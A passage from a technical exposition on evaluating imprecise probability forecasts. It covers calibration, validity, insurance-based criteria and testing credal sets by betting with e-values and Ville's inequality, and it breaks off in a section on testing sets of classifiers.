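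Suppose our commuter loses 20 euros if the train is late, and can avoid the risk by paying 9 euros extra for a bus that is always on time. The forecast of 0.2 to 0.4 gives the train an upper expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8 euros. This is less than the extra 9 euros for the bus, so the commuter takes the train every day and pays an insurer a premium of 8 euros to cover the loss. Here *C* contains just one distribution, and the average loss is 0.3 × 20 = 6 euros. The forecast is sub-calibrated, and the insurer makes 2 euros a day on average.

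The group version of this definition requires the condition to hold when only one group's days are counted. On wet days the average loss is 10 euros but the premium is still 8, so sub-calibration fails. Fröhlich and Williamson suggest grouping cases by the recommended action, so that people can tell whether the loss estimate behind each recommendation is sound. That grouping would not reveal the train model's failure on wet days, because the model recommends the train every day.

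If being late costs 30 euros, the forecast is now calibrated on wet days, on dry days and overall. The train's upper expected loss is 12 euros, so the commuter takes the bus, loses exactly 9 euros and pays a premium of 9. But the forecast's interval is as wrong as before, and on dry days the train would have cost only 3 euros on average. Fair insurance therefore checks whether a forecast correctly predicts the loss from the action it recommends, and a forecast can pass while recommending the worse action. This also makes calibration relative to a decision. Fröhlich and Williamson intend this, because they hold that nobody can evaluate an imprecise forecast without specifying the decision and the process behind the data.

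For closed and convex forecast sets, requiring sub-calibration for every possible loss and for each input separately is equivalent to requiring validity. A valid set always passes because it contains the true distribution, so its upper expectation is at least the true expectation. Conversely, if the true distribution for some input lies outside the set, some gamble has a higher expected value under the true distribution than under any member of the set. If the loss equals that gamble whatever the person does, the premium is too low. Fröhlich and Williamson use this argument to show that shrinking a correct set makes it fail for some loss.

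A calibrated combination offers much weaker protection. In the example of the north and south lines, a late train costs a commuter 20 euros and the bus costs 9. On the north line, the upper expected loss from taking the train is 8 euros, so commuters take it and lose 12 on average. On the south line, the upper expected loss from the train is 10 euros, so they take the bus and lose 9. The average loss is 10.50 euros, but the average premium is only 8.50. The constant 0.35 is still a calibrated combination, but nobody announced it or acted on it. If the average is instead right within each announced interval, the forecast is sub-calibrated for every loss that depends only on the action and the outcome, because everyone who receives the same interval takes the same action.

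For precise forecasts, these ideas are largely equivalent. Fröhlich and Williamson report a theorem by Shengjia Zhao and colleagues that a forecast satisfies a slightly stronger form of the insurance condition for every bounded loss if and only if it is calibrated in distribution. Fröhlich and Williamson add that they could not follow every step of the proof.

### Why the best-scoring forecast can charge too little

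When a single true distribution generates the data, a forecast that leads to good decisions is also calibrated, because we can use the true probabilities given the input both to choose the best action and to predict its average loss correctly. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that such a forecast can be miscalibrated when a set of distributions generates the data.

Their simplest example is a decision about whether to carry an umbrella. Getting wet is a loss of 0.9, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1, and the probability of rain is between 0.05 and 0.15. The worst-case expected loss is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 with the umbrella and 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 without it, so carrying it is better. A precise forecast of 0.15 leads to the same choice, and it gets the best possible worst-case score because the score depends only on the loss from the chosen action. But the forecast implies an expected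 loss of 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085, which is too low if the true probability is 0.05. The interval also leads to carrying the umbrella, and it gives the correct worst-case expected loss of 0.095.

In this case the interval has both virtues, but in a second example it can have only one. A forecaster sees whether the sky is cloudy or sunny but does not know which of two countries the forecast is for. In country A, 40% of days are cloudy, and it rains on 95% of cloudy days and 5% of sunny ones. In country B, 90% of days are cloudy, and it rains on 85% of cloudy days and 15% of sunny ones.

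Carrying an umbrella only under cloudy skies has an average daily loss of 0.029 in country A and 0.027 in country B. For carrying it every day, the losses are 0.059 in A and 0.022 in B. The first plan has the smaller worst-case loss, and a forecaster can recommend it by always announcing country A's probabilities. A forecaster who uses the generalized Bayes rule instead conditions every distribution in the set on what they have observed. They then announce every probability that either country allows, which is 0.85 to 0.95 under cloudy skies and 0.05 to 0.15 under sunny ones, and so recommend carrying the umbrella every day.

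| Forecast | Country A: predicted loss | Country A: actual loss | Country B: predicted loss | Country B: actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A's probabilities | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.009 | 0.027 |
| Generalized Bayes rule | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.023 | 0.022 |

The forecast with the best worst-case score predicts only a third of the actual loss in country B. Fröhlich and Williamson give the shortfall as 0.011, but their inputs give 0.018. Sub-calibration fails with either value. The generalized Bayes rule has no shortfall in either country, but its worst-case loss is about twice as high.

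The two aims diverge because they treat country B differently. To minimize the worst-case loss, the forecaster can concentrate on country A, where even the best plan loses the most, and ignore country B, where the plan does no worse. An insurer has to collect enough in both countries, so it cannot use a forecast that ignores country B.

The generalized Bayes rule considers both countries but takes the worst case separately for each kind of sky. Leaving the umbrella at home on a sunny day is a serious risk only in country B, where sunny days are rare. Once the forecaster conditions on a sunny sky, the rule no longer takes that rarity into account. Grünwald and Halpern identify a condition under which losing this information does no harm. If the set contains every combination of its distributions for the observation with its distributions for the outcome given each observation, then some plan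 is best both before and after the observation. In the umbrella example, this would add a country with A's many sunny days and B's higher chance of rain on them. Carrying an umbrella every day would then have the better worst case, 0.063 against 0.087.

Fröhlich and Williamson prove that the generalized Bayes rule is calibrated for every loss within each group of inputs on which it conditions, provided every distribution in the set gives each group a probability bounded away from zero. No other calibrated forecast based on the same information predicts a lower loss. The rule may be only sub-calibrated over all inputs together, as in the table. There, the highest loss under cloudy skies occurs in country B and the highest loss for umbrella carriers under sunny skies occurs in country A, so no single country incurs both predicted losses.

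They also tested the trade-off on American census data by predicting whether a person has a job, with each of the 50 states as a separate distribution. They approximated the generalized Bayes rule by fitting one simple model per state and taking all 50 predictions as the set. When missing a job-holder carried a loss of 0.7 and wrongly predicting a job carried a loss of 0.3, the set's average loss on held-out data was 0.127 in its worst state, compared with 0.105 for a single model trained to do well in the worst state. But the set was sub-calibrated in almost every comparison, while the precise models sometimes predicted losses that were far too low.

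### Calibrated rules for updating a set

Grünwald and Halpern use "calibrated" in another sense. To judge a rule for updating a credal set after an observation, they compare its results with the original set instead of with data.

Let 𝒫 be a set of joint distributions for an observation *X* and an outcome *Y*. An updating rule turns 𝒫 and an observed value *x* into a set of distributions for *Y*. Group together all the values of *x* for which the rule gives the same set *R*, and call this group *X*ᴿ. The rule is calibrated relative to 𝒫 if

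$$\Pr(Y \mid X \in X_R) \in R \quad \text{for every } \Pr \in \mathcal{P} \text{ and every such } R.$$

A rule is calibrated if, whichever distribution in 𝒫 is the true one, the distribution of *Y* among the cases that receive any given set *R* is a member of *R*. Very wide sets satisfy this easily, so Grünwald and Halpern also define sharp calibration. A calibrated rule is sharply calibrated if no other calibrated rule gives sets that are at least as narrow for every observation and strictly narrower for some.

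They prove that sharply calibrated rules are a form of generalized conditioning. Such a rule divides the possible observations into cells and conditions every distribution in 𝒫 on the cell that contains the observed value. Ordinary conditioning gives each observation its own cell, and ignoring the observation amounts to putting all observations in a single cell. The best division can depend on 𝒫.

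For convex sets, this can be shown by replacing each set *R* in any calibrated rule with the result of conditioning 𝒫 on *X*ᴿ. By the definition of calibration, the new set lies inside *R*, so the forecasts can only narrow. The new rule is also calibrated, even if two groups now receive the same set, because the merged group's distribution is an average of two members of that set, and a convex set contains such averages. A sharply calibrated rule cannot become narrower, so it must already have been conditioning on its groups.

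Walley's example of two coin tosses shows that ordinary conditioning may not be sharply calibrated. Both tosses are fair, but the second may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is 1/2. After seeing the first toss, whichever way it lands, someone who conditions every distribution gets the whole interval from 0 to 1, because the tosses might always match or always differ. Someone who always ignores the first toss gets exactly 1/2. Both rules are calibrated, but only the one that ignores the first toss is sharply calibrated.

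An updating rule can be calibrated in this sense and still give false forecasts. Suppose the train model assumes that the probability of a late train is between 0.2 and 0.4 whatever the weather. A rule that keeps this interval after the model observes the weather is calibrated relative to that assumption, even though the assumption is wrong. We can use Grünwald and Halpern's definition to check whether a rule handles a set of distributions properly, but not whether the set describes the world.

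### Valid statistical procedures

The word "valid" has a second meaning too. The statistician Ryan Martin applies it to procedures that draw conclusions about an unknown constant θ, such as the fixed failure probability of a generator. In Martin (2023), in *Fisher's underworld and the behavioral—statistical reliability balance in scientific inference*, a procedure takes the data *Y* and gives every hypothesis about θ a lower and an upper probability. A hypothesis *H* is a set of possible values, such as "θ is at most 0.05". If nothing is known about θ beforehand, the procedure is valid when

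$$\sup_{\theta \in H} P_\theta\!\left\{\overline{\Pi}_Y(H) < \alpha\right\} \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } H \text{ and every } \alpha \text{ from 0 to 1}.$$

Here $\overline{\Pi}_Y(H)$ is the upper probability the procedure assigns to *H* after seeing the data. The formula limits how often a true hypothesis gets a low upper probability. For example, a true hypothesis may get an upper probability below 0.01 in at most 1% of repeated uses. The same condition, applied to the negation of *H*, limits how often a false hypothesis gets a high lower probability. A more general version allows partial prior information about θ in the form of a credal set.

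For the generator log, a valid procedure can give "θ is at most 0.05" an upper probability of about 0.0035, which is the largest chance of 70 or more failures under that hypothesis. More generally, Martin (2022) describes in *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* how every statistical method that provably controls its error rates has an underlying valid procedure.

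Martin's validity differs from the validity of a credal set. A credal set is valid if, for every input, it contains the true distribution of the outcome. Martin's condition concerns hypotheses about a constant. It guarantees an error rate over repeated use, so a valid procedure can still mislead in any one case.

The condition rules out many precise procedures. Suppose a generator's true failure probability θ is 0.03, and a statistician starts with a uniform prior and observes 100 demands. Whatever the outcomes, the statistician will give a probability above 0.99 to the false hypothesis that θ lies outside the range from 0.0299 to 0.0301, because the posterior is too spread out to put even 1% of its weight on such a narrow range. Validity allows a false hypothesis to get a probability this high at most 1% of the time. Martin and colleagues call this problem false confidence, and they proved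 that every precise procedure has it when there is no prior information.

Cunen and other statisticians have dismissed false confidence as unimportant. Martin replies that it can cost a statistician money. The statistician in the example will pay 99 cents for a ticket that pays 1 euro if the hypothesis is true, and will lose the 99 cents every time. More generally, Martin proves that whenever validity fails, an opponent can find a bet that the statistician will accept whatever the data show, but that loses money on average under some distribution in the statistician's model.

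## Testing an imprecise forecast by betting against it

A sceptic can bet against a forecaster much as the hypothetical opponent does in Martin's argument, but using the forecaster's actual record, one round at a time. If the sceptic starts with 1 euro, never goes into debt and ends up with 40, the forecaster's prices were probably wrong. This test works for credal sets as well as single probabilities.

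### The rules of the game

The sceptic's wealth starts at *W*₀ = 1. Each round *t* has three steps:

1. The forecaster announces a credal set *C*ₜ.
2. The sceptic picks a gamble *g*ₜ whose upper expectation over *C*ₜ is at most 0 and whose worst payoff is no lower than −*W*ₜ₋₁.
3. Both players see the outcome *x*ₜ, and the sceptic's wealth changes to *W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ(*x*ₜ).

The first condition in step 2 means that no distribution in the set gives the sceptic an expected profit, and the second keeps the sceptic out of debt.

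Under the generator forecast of 0.02 to 0.05, the sceptic may pay 0.05, the forecaster's selling price, for the ticket that pays 1 if the generator fails. The purchase has expected value *p* − 0.05, which is never positive for a failure probability *p* in the interval. The sceptic may not buy at 0.04, because the expected gain would be 0.01 if *p* were 0.05. Similarly, the sceptic may sell the ticket at 0.02 but not at 0.03.

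Derr and Williamson (2024), in *Forecast Evaluation and the Relationship of Regret and Calibration*, call a gamble available if its upper expectation is at most 0. The sceptic can add two available gambles, or scale one up, and the result is still available. A gamble that can never win is always available, but one that wins whatever happens is not. Derr and Williamson prove that each closed collection of gambles with these properties corresponds to exactly one closed, convex credal set. Announcing a credal set is therefore equivalent to announcing which gambles are available. Under the vacuous forecast, only gambles that can never win are available.

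A forecaster who says only that repairs take 3 hours on average implicitly gives a credal set containing every distribution with that mean. A theorem of Derr and Williamson implies that, up to approximation, every available gamble pays at most *a*(*y* − 3) for some number *a*, where *y* is the repair time. If repairs take between 0 and 10 hours, a sceptic with wealth 1 can choose any *a* from −1/7 to 1/3 without risking debt.

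Derr and Williamson mainly use the game to compare measures of forecast quality, imagining gamblers who know the outcomes in advance. Suppose such a gambler knows that the generator will fail on 7% of demands and may buy one ticket per demand at 0.05. The average gain is 0.02 per ticket, the distance from the observed rate to the interval. Several standard measures of calibration are such a gambler's winnings. But these measures don't provide a false-alarm rate, because a gambler who knows the outcomes can also exploit chance fluctuations, which a sceptic who has to bet before each outcome cannot do.

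### Why high wealth is evidence

Suppose the forecasts are true on the varying reading, so that after every possible history the next outcome has some distribution in *C*ₜ. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, then limits the chance that the sceptic ever becomes rich:

$$P\left(W_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha.$$

To prove it, let the sceptic stop betting as soon as wealth reaches 1/α. The expected gain in each round is at most 0, whatever happened before, because the gamble has a non-positive expected value under every distribution in *C*ₜ. The expected wealth after *n* rounds is therefore at most 1. Wealth is never negative, and it is at least 1/α if the sceptic has reached the threshold by round *n*, so

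$$1 \;\ge\; E(W_n) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, P(\text{wealth reaches } 1/\alpha \text{ by round } n).$$

The probability of reaching the threshold by round *n* is thus at most α for every *n*, so the bound also holds for a game with no time limit.

The proof makes no assumption about how the distributions change from round to round, as long as each stays in the announced set, so the bound also covers the fixed reading. Saha and Ramdas (2024) use the same property in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* to protect a test against an adversary who looks at the earlier data before deciding how to corrupt the next observation.

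Statisticians usually write the sceptic's wealth after *n* rounds as the product of the factors *e*ₜ = *W*ₜ/*W*ₜ₋₁. Each factor is non-negative and its upper expectation over *C*ₜ is at most 1, so it is an e-value for the forecast in round *t*. The product is itself an e-value for the whole record. It depends only on the forecasts actually made, not on what the forecaster would have said after some other history. *Imprecise probability trees* also requires this property of a good score.

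Shafer (2006), in *The Game-Theoretic Framework for Probability*, summarizes Ville's principle as the rule that you will not get rich without risking bankruptcy. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk built a theory of probability on this rule. Its theorems describe what a sceptic can achieve against every possible sequence of outcomes. For example, a sceptic can bet against the generator forecast so that each failure multiplies wealth by 0.06/0.05 and each success multiplies it by 0.94/0.95. If the failure rate in the log keeps returning above 5.5%, however long the log becomes, the sceptic's wealth has no upper limit, whether or not the failures have a probability.

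### Stopping early and carrying on

Because Ville's inequality covers all rounds at once, the sceptic can check the wealth after every outcome, reject the forecast as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, or extend a promising test. An ordinary test guarantees its false-alarm rate only if the sample size is fixed in advance.

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, illustrate the problem with the example of a weather forecaster who updates a prediction model and plans to test it after a year. After six months she notices a strong bias. She cannot use an ordinary test on the data so far, because she chose when to test after looking at them. If she waits, the bias may reverse in the second half of the year and cancel out. Arnold and colleagues report that such reversals occur in real weather forecasts.

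Repeated checking with an ordinary test can make a false alarm certain. Suppose the generator's failure probability is exactly 0.05, and somebody applies an ordinary 5% test of "at most 0.05" after every demand. By the law of the iterated logarithm, they will eventually reject the true forecast with probability 1. But a sceptic who bets against the forecast and rejects it when their wealth reaches 20 will reject it with probability at most 0.05, even if the test never ends.

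### Betting on the generator log

Before the first demand, suppose a sceptic suspects that the generator's failure rate is 0.07, above the forecast range of 0.02 to 0.05. The sceptic bets against the upper bound by using the ratio of the two probabilities for each outcome:

$$e(\text{fails}) = \frac{0.07}{0.05} = 1.4, \qquad e(\text{starts}) = \frac{0.93}{0.95} \approx 0.979.$$

This amounts to spending about 2.1% of current wealth on tickets at 0.05 each. The expected value of the factor is exactly 1 if the failure probability is 0.05 and lower if the probability is lower, so the bet is available. After 70 failures in 1,000 demands, the sceptic has

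$$W_{1000} = 1.4^{70} \times \left(\tfrac{0.93}{0.95}\right)^{930} \approx 43.$$

With 60 failures, the wealth would be only about 1.2, even though 60 also exceeds the 50 that the forecast allows on average.

This bet cannot detect a failure rate that is too low. To cover both possibilities, the sceptic can put half the money in a second account and use it to sell tickets at 0.02, betting as if the true rate were 0.01. Each failure then halves the second account, and each success adds about 1%. After 70 failures the second account holds almost nothing, but the first holds about 21.6, half of 43.2. That exceeds 20, the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the sceptic can reject the forecast. With 69 failures, the sceptic would have had only about 15, which is not enough to reject it.

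The same log is much stronger evidence against the forecast under an ordinary test, since the forecast gives 70 or more failures a probability of at most about 0.0035. The comparable number from the betting test is the inverse of the e-value, 1/21.6, or about 0.046. It is more cautious because the betting test allows stopping at any time, tests both ends of the interval, and bets on a rate chosen in advance.

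The effect on power is smaller. An ordinary 5% test of the upper bound with exactly 1,000 demands rejects at 63 or more failures, and its power is about 0.82 if the true rate is 0.07. A sceptic who bets all the money against the upper bound needs 68 failures to have a wealth of 20 at demand 1,000, but can also reject if wealth reached 20 earlier and then fell. The power of this betting test is a little over 0.7 at the same true rate.

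The ordinary test is also a betting strategy. As Shafer explains, Ville proved that whenever an event has probability below 1/*c*, some strategy turns 1 euro into *c* euros if the event happens, without risking debt. For credal sets, the same is true with the upper probability in place of the probability. The upper probability of 63 or more failures is about 0.038, so a sceptic can turn 1 euro into about 26 euros if there are at least 63 failures, and end with nothing otherwise. With 62 failures, this sceptic has no money left and the test is over, while the sceptic who bet as if the rate were 0.07 would still have about 2.50 euros and could continue.

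### How long a test takes

Since wealth is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and we can estimate how fast it grows. If the true failure rate is *q* and the sceptic bets against 0.05 as if the rate were *r*, the expected change in log wealth per demand is

$$G(q, r) = q \log\frac{r}{0.05} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-r}{0.95}.$$

This growth rate is largest when *r* = *q*. It then equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from *q* to 0.05, a standard measure of how easily data from one distribution can be told apart from data from another. For any two distributions it is

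$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

For *q* = 0.07 the growth rate is about 0.00377 per demand. Wealth reaches 20 when log wealth has risen from 0 to log 20, or about 3.00, so the test should take about 3.00/0.00377 ≈ 800 demands.

By Abraham Wald's identity, expected log wealth at stopping equals the growth rate times the expected number of demands. The last demand can raise the sceptic's wealth to at most 1.4 times the threshold, so the expected number of demands is between 796 and 885. If half the money is in the second account, the first account must reach 40, which takes about 980 demands.

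A smaller error takes much longer to detect. If the true rate is 0.055 and the sceptic bets accordingly, the growth rate is about 0.000255 and the test takes about 11,700 demands. The error is a quarter as large as before, but the test takes about fifteen times as long. For a true rate of 0.051, it would take about 286,000 demands. A backup generator might not be called on that many times in its working life, so in practice nobody could distinguish a failure rate of 0.051 from one the forecast allows.

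These figures assume that the sceptic guesses the true rate correctly. Someone who bets as if the rate were 0.07 makes money in the long run only if the true rate is above about 0.0595, so they would lose money if it were 0.055. Low wealth may therefore be due to badly chosen bets rather than a good forecast.

A sceptic who is unsure of the rate can divide the starting money among several bets. The table shows the wealth after 1,000 demands for each of five bets against the upper bound, and for an equal split among them.

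| Bets as if the rate were | 60 failures | 70 failures | 80 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 2.1 | 5.8 | 16 |
| 0.06 | 2.7 | 18.6 | 128 |
| 0.07 | 1.2 | 43.2 | 1,545 |
| 0.08 | 0.14 | 21.3 | 3,226 |
| 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.17 | 302 |
| Equal split | 1.2 | 17.8 | 1,043 |

With 70 failures, the equal split falls just short of 20. But it always has at least a fifth of the best account's wealth, and in a long log, where wealth grows exponentially, a factor of five adds little delay. The sceptic must choose the accounts before seeing the data, because picking the best row afterwards would invalidate the false-alarm rate.

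### Why a bettor can test only the convex hull

Suppose there are finitely many possible outcomes, the forecaster announces the same set *C* in every round, and each outcome is drawn independently from the same true distribution *q*. The sceptic then has a strategy that makes their wealth grow without limit if and only if *q* lies outside the closed convex hull of *C*.

One direction is easy. The closed convex hull of *C* has the same upper expectations as *C*. So if *q* is in the hull, every available gamble has an expected value of at most 0 under *q*, and therefore Ville's inequality also applies to *q*.

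For the other direction, suppose *q* lies outside the closed convex hull. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there is a gamble *f* and a number *c* such that

$$E_p(f) \le c \;\text{ for every } p \in C, \qquad E_q(f) > c.$$

The gamble *g* = *f* − *c* is then available and has a positive expected value under *q*. In each round, the sceptic multiplies *g* by a small fraction λ of current wealth, so wealth changes by the factor 1 + λ*g*. The growth rate E_q[log(1 + λ*g*)] is 0 at λ = 0, and its slope there is E_q(*g*) > 0. The growth rate is therefore positive for small enough λ, and wealth grows exponentially by the law of large numbers.

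*The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2024) extends this result to arbitrary sets and outcome spaces. It replaces the convex hull with the "effective null hypothesis", which contains everything that no e-value for *C* can provide evidence against.

On the varying reading, no test can detect a distribution that is inside the hull but outside the set, even a test that does not bet round by round. Suppose a mechanic claims that the generator's failure probability is always either 0.02 or 0.05, depending on its condition. The set contains just two distributions, and its hull is the whole interval from 0.02 to 0.05. Suppose also that the real probability is 0.035 at every demand.

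Suppose somebody secretly flips a fair coin before each demand to set the failure probability to 0.02 or 0.05. The mechanic's claim allows every resulting sequence of probabilities, so a test with a false-alarm rate of α rejects with probability at most α for each sequence, and hence also on average over all the flips. Averaged over the flips, each demand fails independently with probability 0.035. The test's power against a constant failure probability of 0.035 is therefore no higher than its false-alarm rate.

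The same argument works with more distributions, unequal weights, and weights that depend on the past. It therefore covers every process whose distributions stay in the convex hull, and taking limits covers the boundary. *Imprecise probability trees* shows, in a closely related result, that the lowest expected value over a whole tree of outcomes can be found from only the corners of each credal set.

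On the fixed reading, the mechanic makes the testable claim that one of the two probabilities applies to the whole log. The sceptic can calculate two running likelihood ratios, comparing 0.035 with 0.02 and with 0.05, and use the smaller. If the true probability is 0.02, the first ratio is the wealth from a fair bet, and the smaller ratio cannot exceed it. The same holds for the second ratio if the true probability is 0.05. The smaller ratio therefore satisfies Ville's inequality in both cases.

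After 2,000 demands with 70 failures, the smaller ratio is about 194, which is strong evidence against both probabilities. No round-by-round bet against the mechanic's set could have produced this result, because every such bet has an expected value of at most 0 when the probability is 0.035. Statisticians call a statistic like the smaller ratio an e-process. For each distribution in the hypothesis, it never exceeds some fair wealth, which may differ from one distribution to another.

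### The best bet against a set

The separating hyperplane proves that a profitable bet exists but doesn't identify the best one. A sceptic who suspects a particular distribution *q* would naturally choose the bet with the highest growth rate under *q*. For the generator, that bet was the likelihood ratio of 0.07 to 0.05, the point of the interval nearest to 0.07. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) gives the general version for hypotheses of the form "the parameter is at most θ₀".

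The same idea works for any closed, convex set *C* over finitely many outcomes, as long as some member is a finite divergence from *q*. Let *p*\* be the member that makes D(*q* ‖ *p*) smallest. Statisticians call it the reverse information projection of *q* onto *C*. The best bet is

$$e^*(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p^*(x)}.$$

The rules allow *e*\* because E_p(*e*\*) is at most 1 for every *p* in *C*. If we move a little way from *p*\* towards any other *p* in *C*, the divergence cannot fall, because *p*\* already minimizes it. Its rate of change at *p*\*, 1 − E_p(*e*\*), therefore cannot be negative.

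To see that it is the best, compare it with any other e-value *e*. Since *e*\* is the ratio of *q* to *p*\*,

$$E_q\!\left(\frac{e}{e^*}\right) \le E_{p^*}(e) \le 1.$$

The logarithm is concave, so the expected value of log(*e*/*e*\*) under *q* is at most log 1 = 0. No other bet therefore grows faster on average than *e*\*, whose growth rate is D(*q* ‖ *p*\*).

Larsson and colleagues reverse this argument by starting with the numeraire, which they define as the positive e-value for which the ratio of any other e-value to it has an expected value of at most 1 under *q*. In finance, a numeraire is the asset used to measure the value of all others. Larsson and colleagues prove that a numeraire exists for every hypothesis and every *q*, and that it is the bet with the highest growth rate. They then use it to define the projection. This definition also works when the divergence is infinite, for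 instance because *q* allows an outcome that every member of *C* rules out. The numeraire is infinite for such an outcome, since a single occurrence refutes the forecast. Lardy, Grünwald and Harremoës (2023), in *Reverse Information Projections and Optimal E-statistics*, had already extended the projection to infinite divergences under some assumptions.

The earlier blood-group forecast leaves a third of the weight open and gives group A a probability of at least 1/6. Suppose the true probabilities of A, B and O are 1/12, 1/4 and 2/3, so that only the probability of A is outside its range. The projection raises it to 1/6 and reduces the other two in proportion, to 5/22 and 20/33. The best bet halves the sceptic's wealth when a patient has group A and multiplies it by 1.1 when the patient has B or O. It treats B and O alike because the forecast is wrong only about how often A occurs. The growth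 rate is about 0.030, so the sceptic's wealth takes about 100 patients to reach 20.

This kind of credal set is well known in robust statistics. In a 1965 paper on robust testing, Peter Huber used it to describe data in which a fraction, here one third, is contamination that could come from anywhere. The factor of 1.1 is a cap, which arises because the forecaster can attribute any excess of one outcome to the contamination. Without the contamination, the likelihood ratio could be much larger for some outcomes than for others. As Saha and Ramdas explain, Huber's test caps the likelihood ratio so that a single extreme observation cannot decide the result.

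### When the alternative is also a set

A sceptic may suspect a range of distributions rather than just one, for example that the generator's failure rate is somewhere between 0.07 and 0.10. A cautious sceptic can choose the bet with the highest worst-case growth rate over this range. In many problems, this bet comes from a least favourable pair, which is the distribution from the forecast and the distribution from the sceptic's alternative that are hardest to tell apart.

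*Optimal e-variables under constraints* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives the exact condition for a pair of distributions, one from each set, to be least favourable. Every likelihood-ratio test between the two must have its highest error rates at those two, compared with the other distributions in their sets. The likelihood ratio of such a pair is the best worst-case bet. For the generator the pair is 0.05 and 0.07, so the sceptic should again use the factors 1.4 and 0.979.

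In 1973, Huber and Volker Strassen proved that least favourable pairs exist for a large class of credal sets. Their main condition is that the upper probabilities satisfy

$$\overline{P}(A \cup B) + \overline{P}(A \cap B) \le \overline{P}(A) + \overline{P}(B)$$

for all events *A* and *B*. Huber's contamination sets satisfy it, as do sets that contain every distribution within a given distance of a reference, where distance means the largest difference in the probability of any event.

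*Optimal e-variables under constraints* also considers sceptics who cannot bet freely, for example because the owner of a log adds random errors to each entry to protect privacy. Saha and Ramdas show that a sceptic who suspects a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 should normally stake 20% of their wealth on heads to test whether the coin is fair. If the owner reports each flip correctly with probability 0.73, the best stake falls to about 9%, and the test takes nearly five times as long.

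Worst-case bets are slow when the forecast is badly wrong. If the generator's true failure rate is 0.10, a sceptic who bets as if it were 0.07 needs about 207 demands to reach a wealth of 20, while one who bets as if it were 0.10 needs about 145. Often there is also no natural alternative set, because the sceptic only wants to know whether the forecast is wrong.

Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, therefore let the sceptic learn the distribution during the test. In each round, the sceptic estimates it from earlier outcomes and places the bet that would be best if the estimate were exact. Every such bet is available, so a poor estimate can slow the test but cannot raise the false-alarm rate. The method works for credal sets that contain every distribution within a given distance of a reference. The generator forecast is one such set because it contains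 every failure probability within 0.015 of 0.035.

If there are *K* possible outcomes and the true distribution stays the same, expected log wealth after *n* rounds falls short of what a sceptic with perfect knowledge could achieve by at most

$$\log \binom{n + K - 1}{K - 1}.$$

For the generator, this is log(*n* + 1). With a true rate of 0.07, the bound guarantees that expected log wealth reaches log 20 after about 2,900 demands, compared with 800 for a sceptic who knew the rate from the start. Not knowing the rate lengthens a stricter test by a smaller proportion, because log wealth grows in proportion to *n* while the shortfall grows only logarithmically. Saha and Ramdas prove that the expected sample size approaches log(1/α) divided by the smallest divergence from the true distribution to the set. They cite a lower bound by Agrawal and co-authors, which shows that no test with the same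 false-alarm rate can improve on this limit.

For true distributions close to the edge of the credal set, Saha and Ramdas add a second betting strategy and split the starting money between it and the first. Let Γ be the smallest divergence from the true distribution to the set. With a fixed false-alarm rate, the expected sample size then grows in proportion to log log(1/Γ)/Γ as Γ approaches 0, which is again the best possible order of growth.

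These results treat each round separately and multiply the best single-round bets together. *E-values and sequential power-one tests for monotonicity and unimodality* (2026) proves that, for a hypothesis about the shape of a distribution, this product is also the best bet on the whole record at any finite stopping time. On the fixed reading, the product is not always the best bet. For example, with the mechanic's two-point set, the best single-round bet against 0.035 is not to bet, while the smaller of the two likelihood ratios grows without limit.

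Finding the projection can be computationally hard for larger models. *Optimal Posterior E-values with Non-Convex Parameter Sets with Applications to Voting Systems* (2026) describes a standard method, due to Li. The method starts with the member of the set that has the smallest divergence from *q*. At each later step *k*, it mixes in another member with weight 2/(*k* + 1), choosing the one that brings the mixture closest to *q*. The mixtures converge to the projection, but each step requires a search through the whole set, which can be difficult if the set has many dimensions or is not convex. A sceptic who stops the search early should check that the resulting likelihood ratio has an upper expectation of at most 1, since Ville's inequality does not apply otherwise.

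## Testing sets of predictors on labelled data

The generator forecast was the same at every demand, so all 1,000 demands were evidence about one interval. A machine-learning classifier, however, makes a new forecast for every input. Its credal set often comes from an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task whose answers differ somewhat, and contains all weighted averages of their predictions. A photograph might get a probability of 0.6 to 0.8 for "cat", but the test data usually contain that photograph only once, with one label.

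### One label for each input

A single label gives very little evidence about whether such a forecast is correct. The forecast could be right even if the label is "dog", because it gave other animals a probability of at least 0.2, and it could be wrong even if the label is "cat", because the true probability of "cat" could be 0.3.

Adding more photographs does not solve the problem. Suppose a forecaster gives every photograph in a collection a probability of 0.2 to 0.4 for "cat". In one world, each photograph gets the label "cat" with probability 0.3 whenever somebody labels it, so the credal sets are valid because each contains the true distribution for its input. In another world, somebody fixed each photograph's label in advance by flipping a coin that gave "cat" with probability 0.3. The true probability of "cat" is then 0 or 1 for every photograph, so the interval never contains it.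 But as long as no photograph comes up twice, the labels have the same distribution in both worlds. A test therefore rejects the invalid forecast no more often, on average, than the valid one, as with the secret coin flips behind the mechanic's generator.

Labelled data can refute validity, for instance if 60% of the photographs show cats, but cannot confirm it without a further assumption. Researchers can pool inputs that get similar predictions and check only the average frequencies, which tests calibration instead of validity. They can collect many labels for each input and assume that these are independent draws from the distribution the model is meant to predict. They can generate labels from a known distribution and assume that real data behave similarly. Or they can have the model predict a set of labels that usually contains the outcome, which requires only that new cases resemble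 old ones.

### The test for a calibrated combination

*On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (Mortier, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) tests the null hypothesis that some weighted average of the predictors is calibrated, with the same weights for every input. Jürgens and colleagues let the weights depend on the input. Every valid set has a calibrated combination, so correctly rejecting the null hypothesis also shows that the set is not valid.

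The newer test has four steps:

1. On one part of the data, train a small network that takes an input and returns a weight for each predictor.
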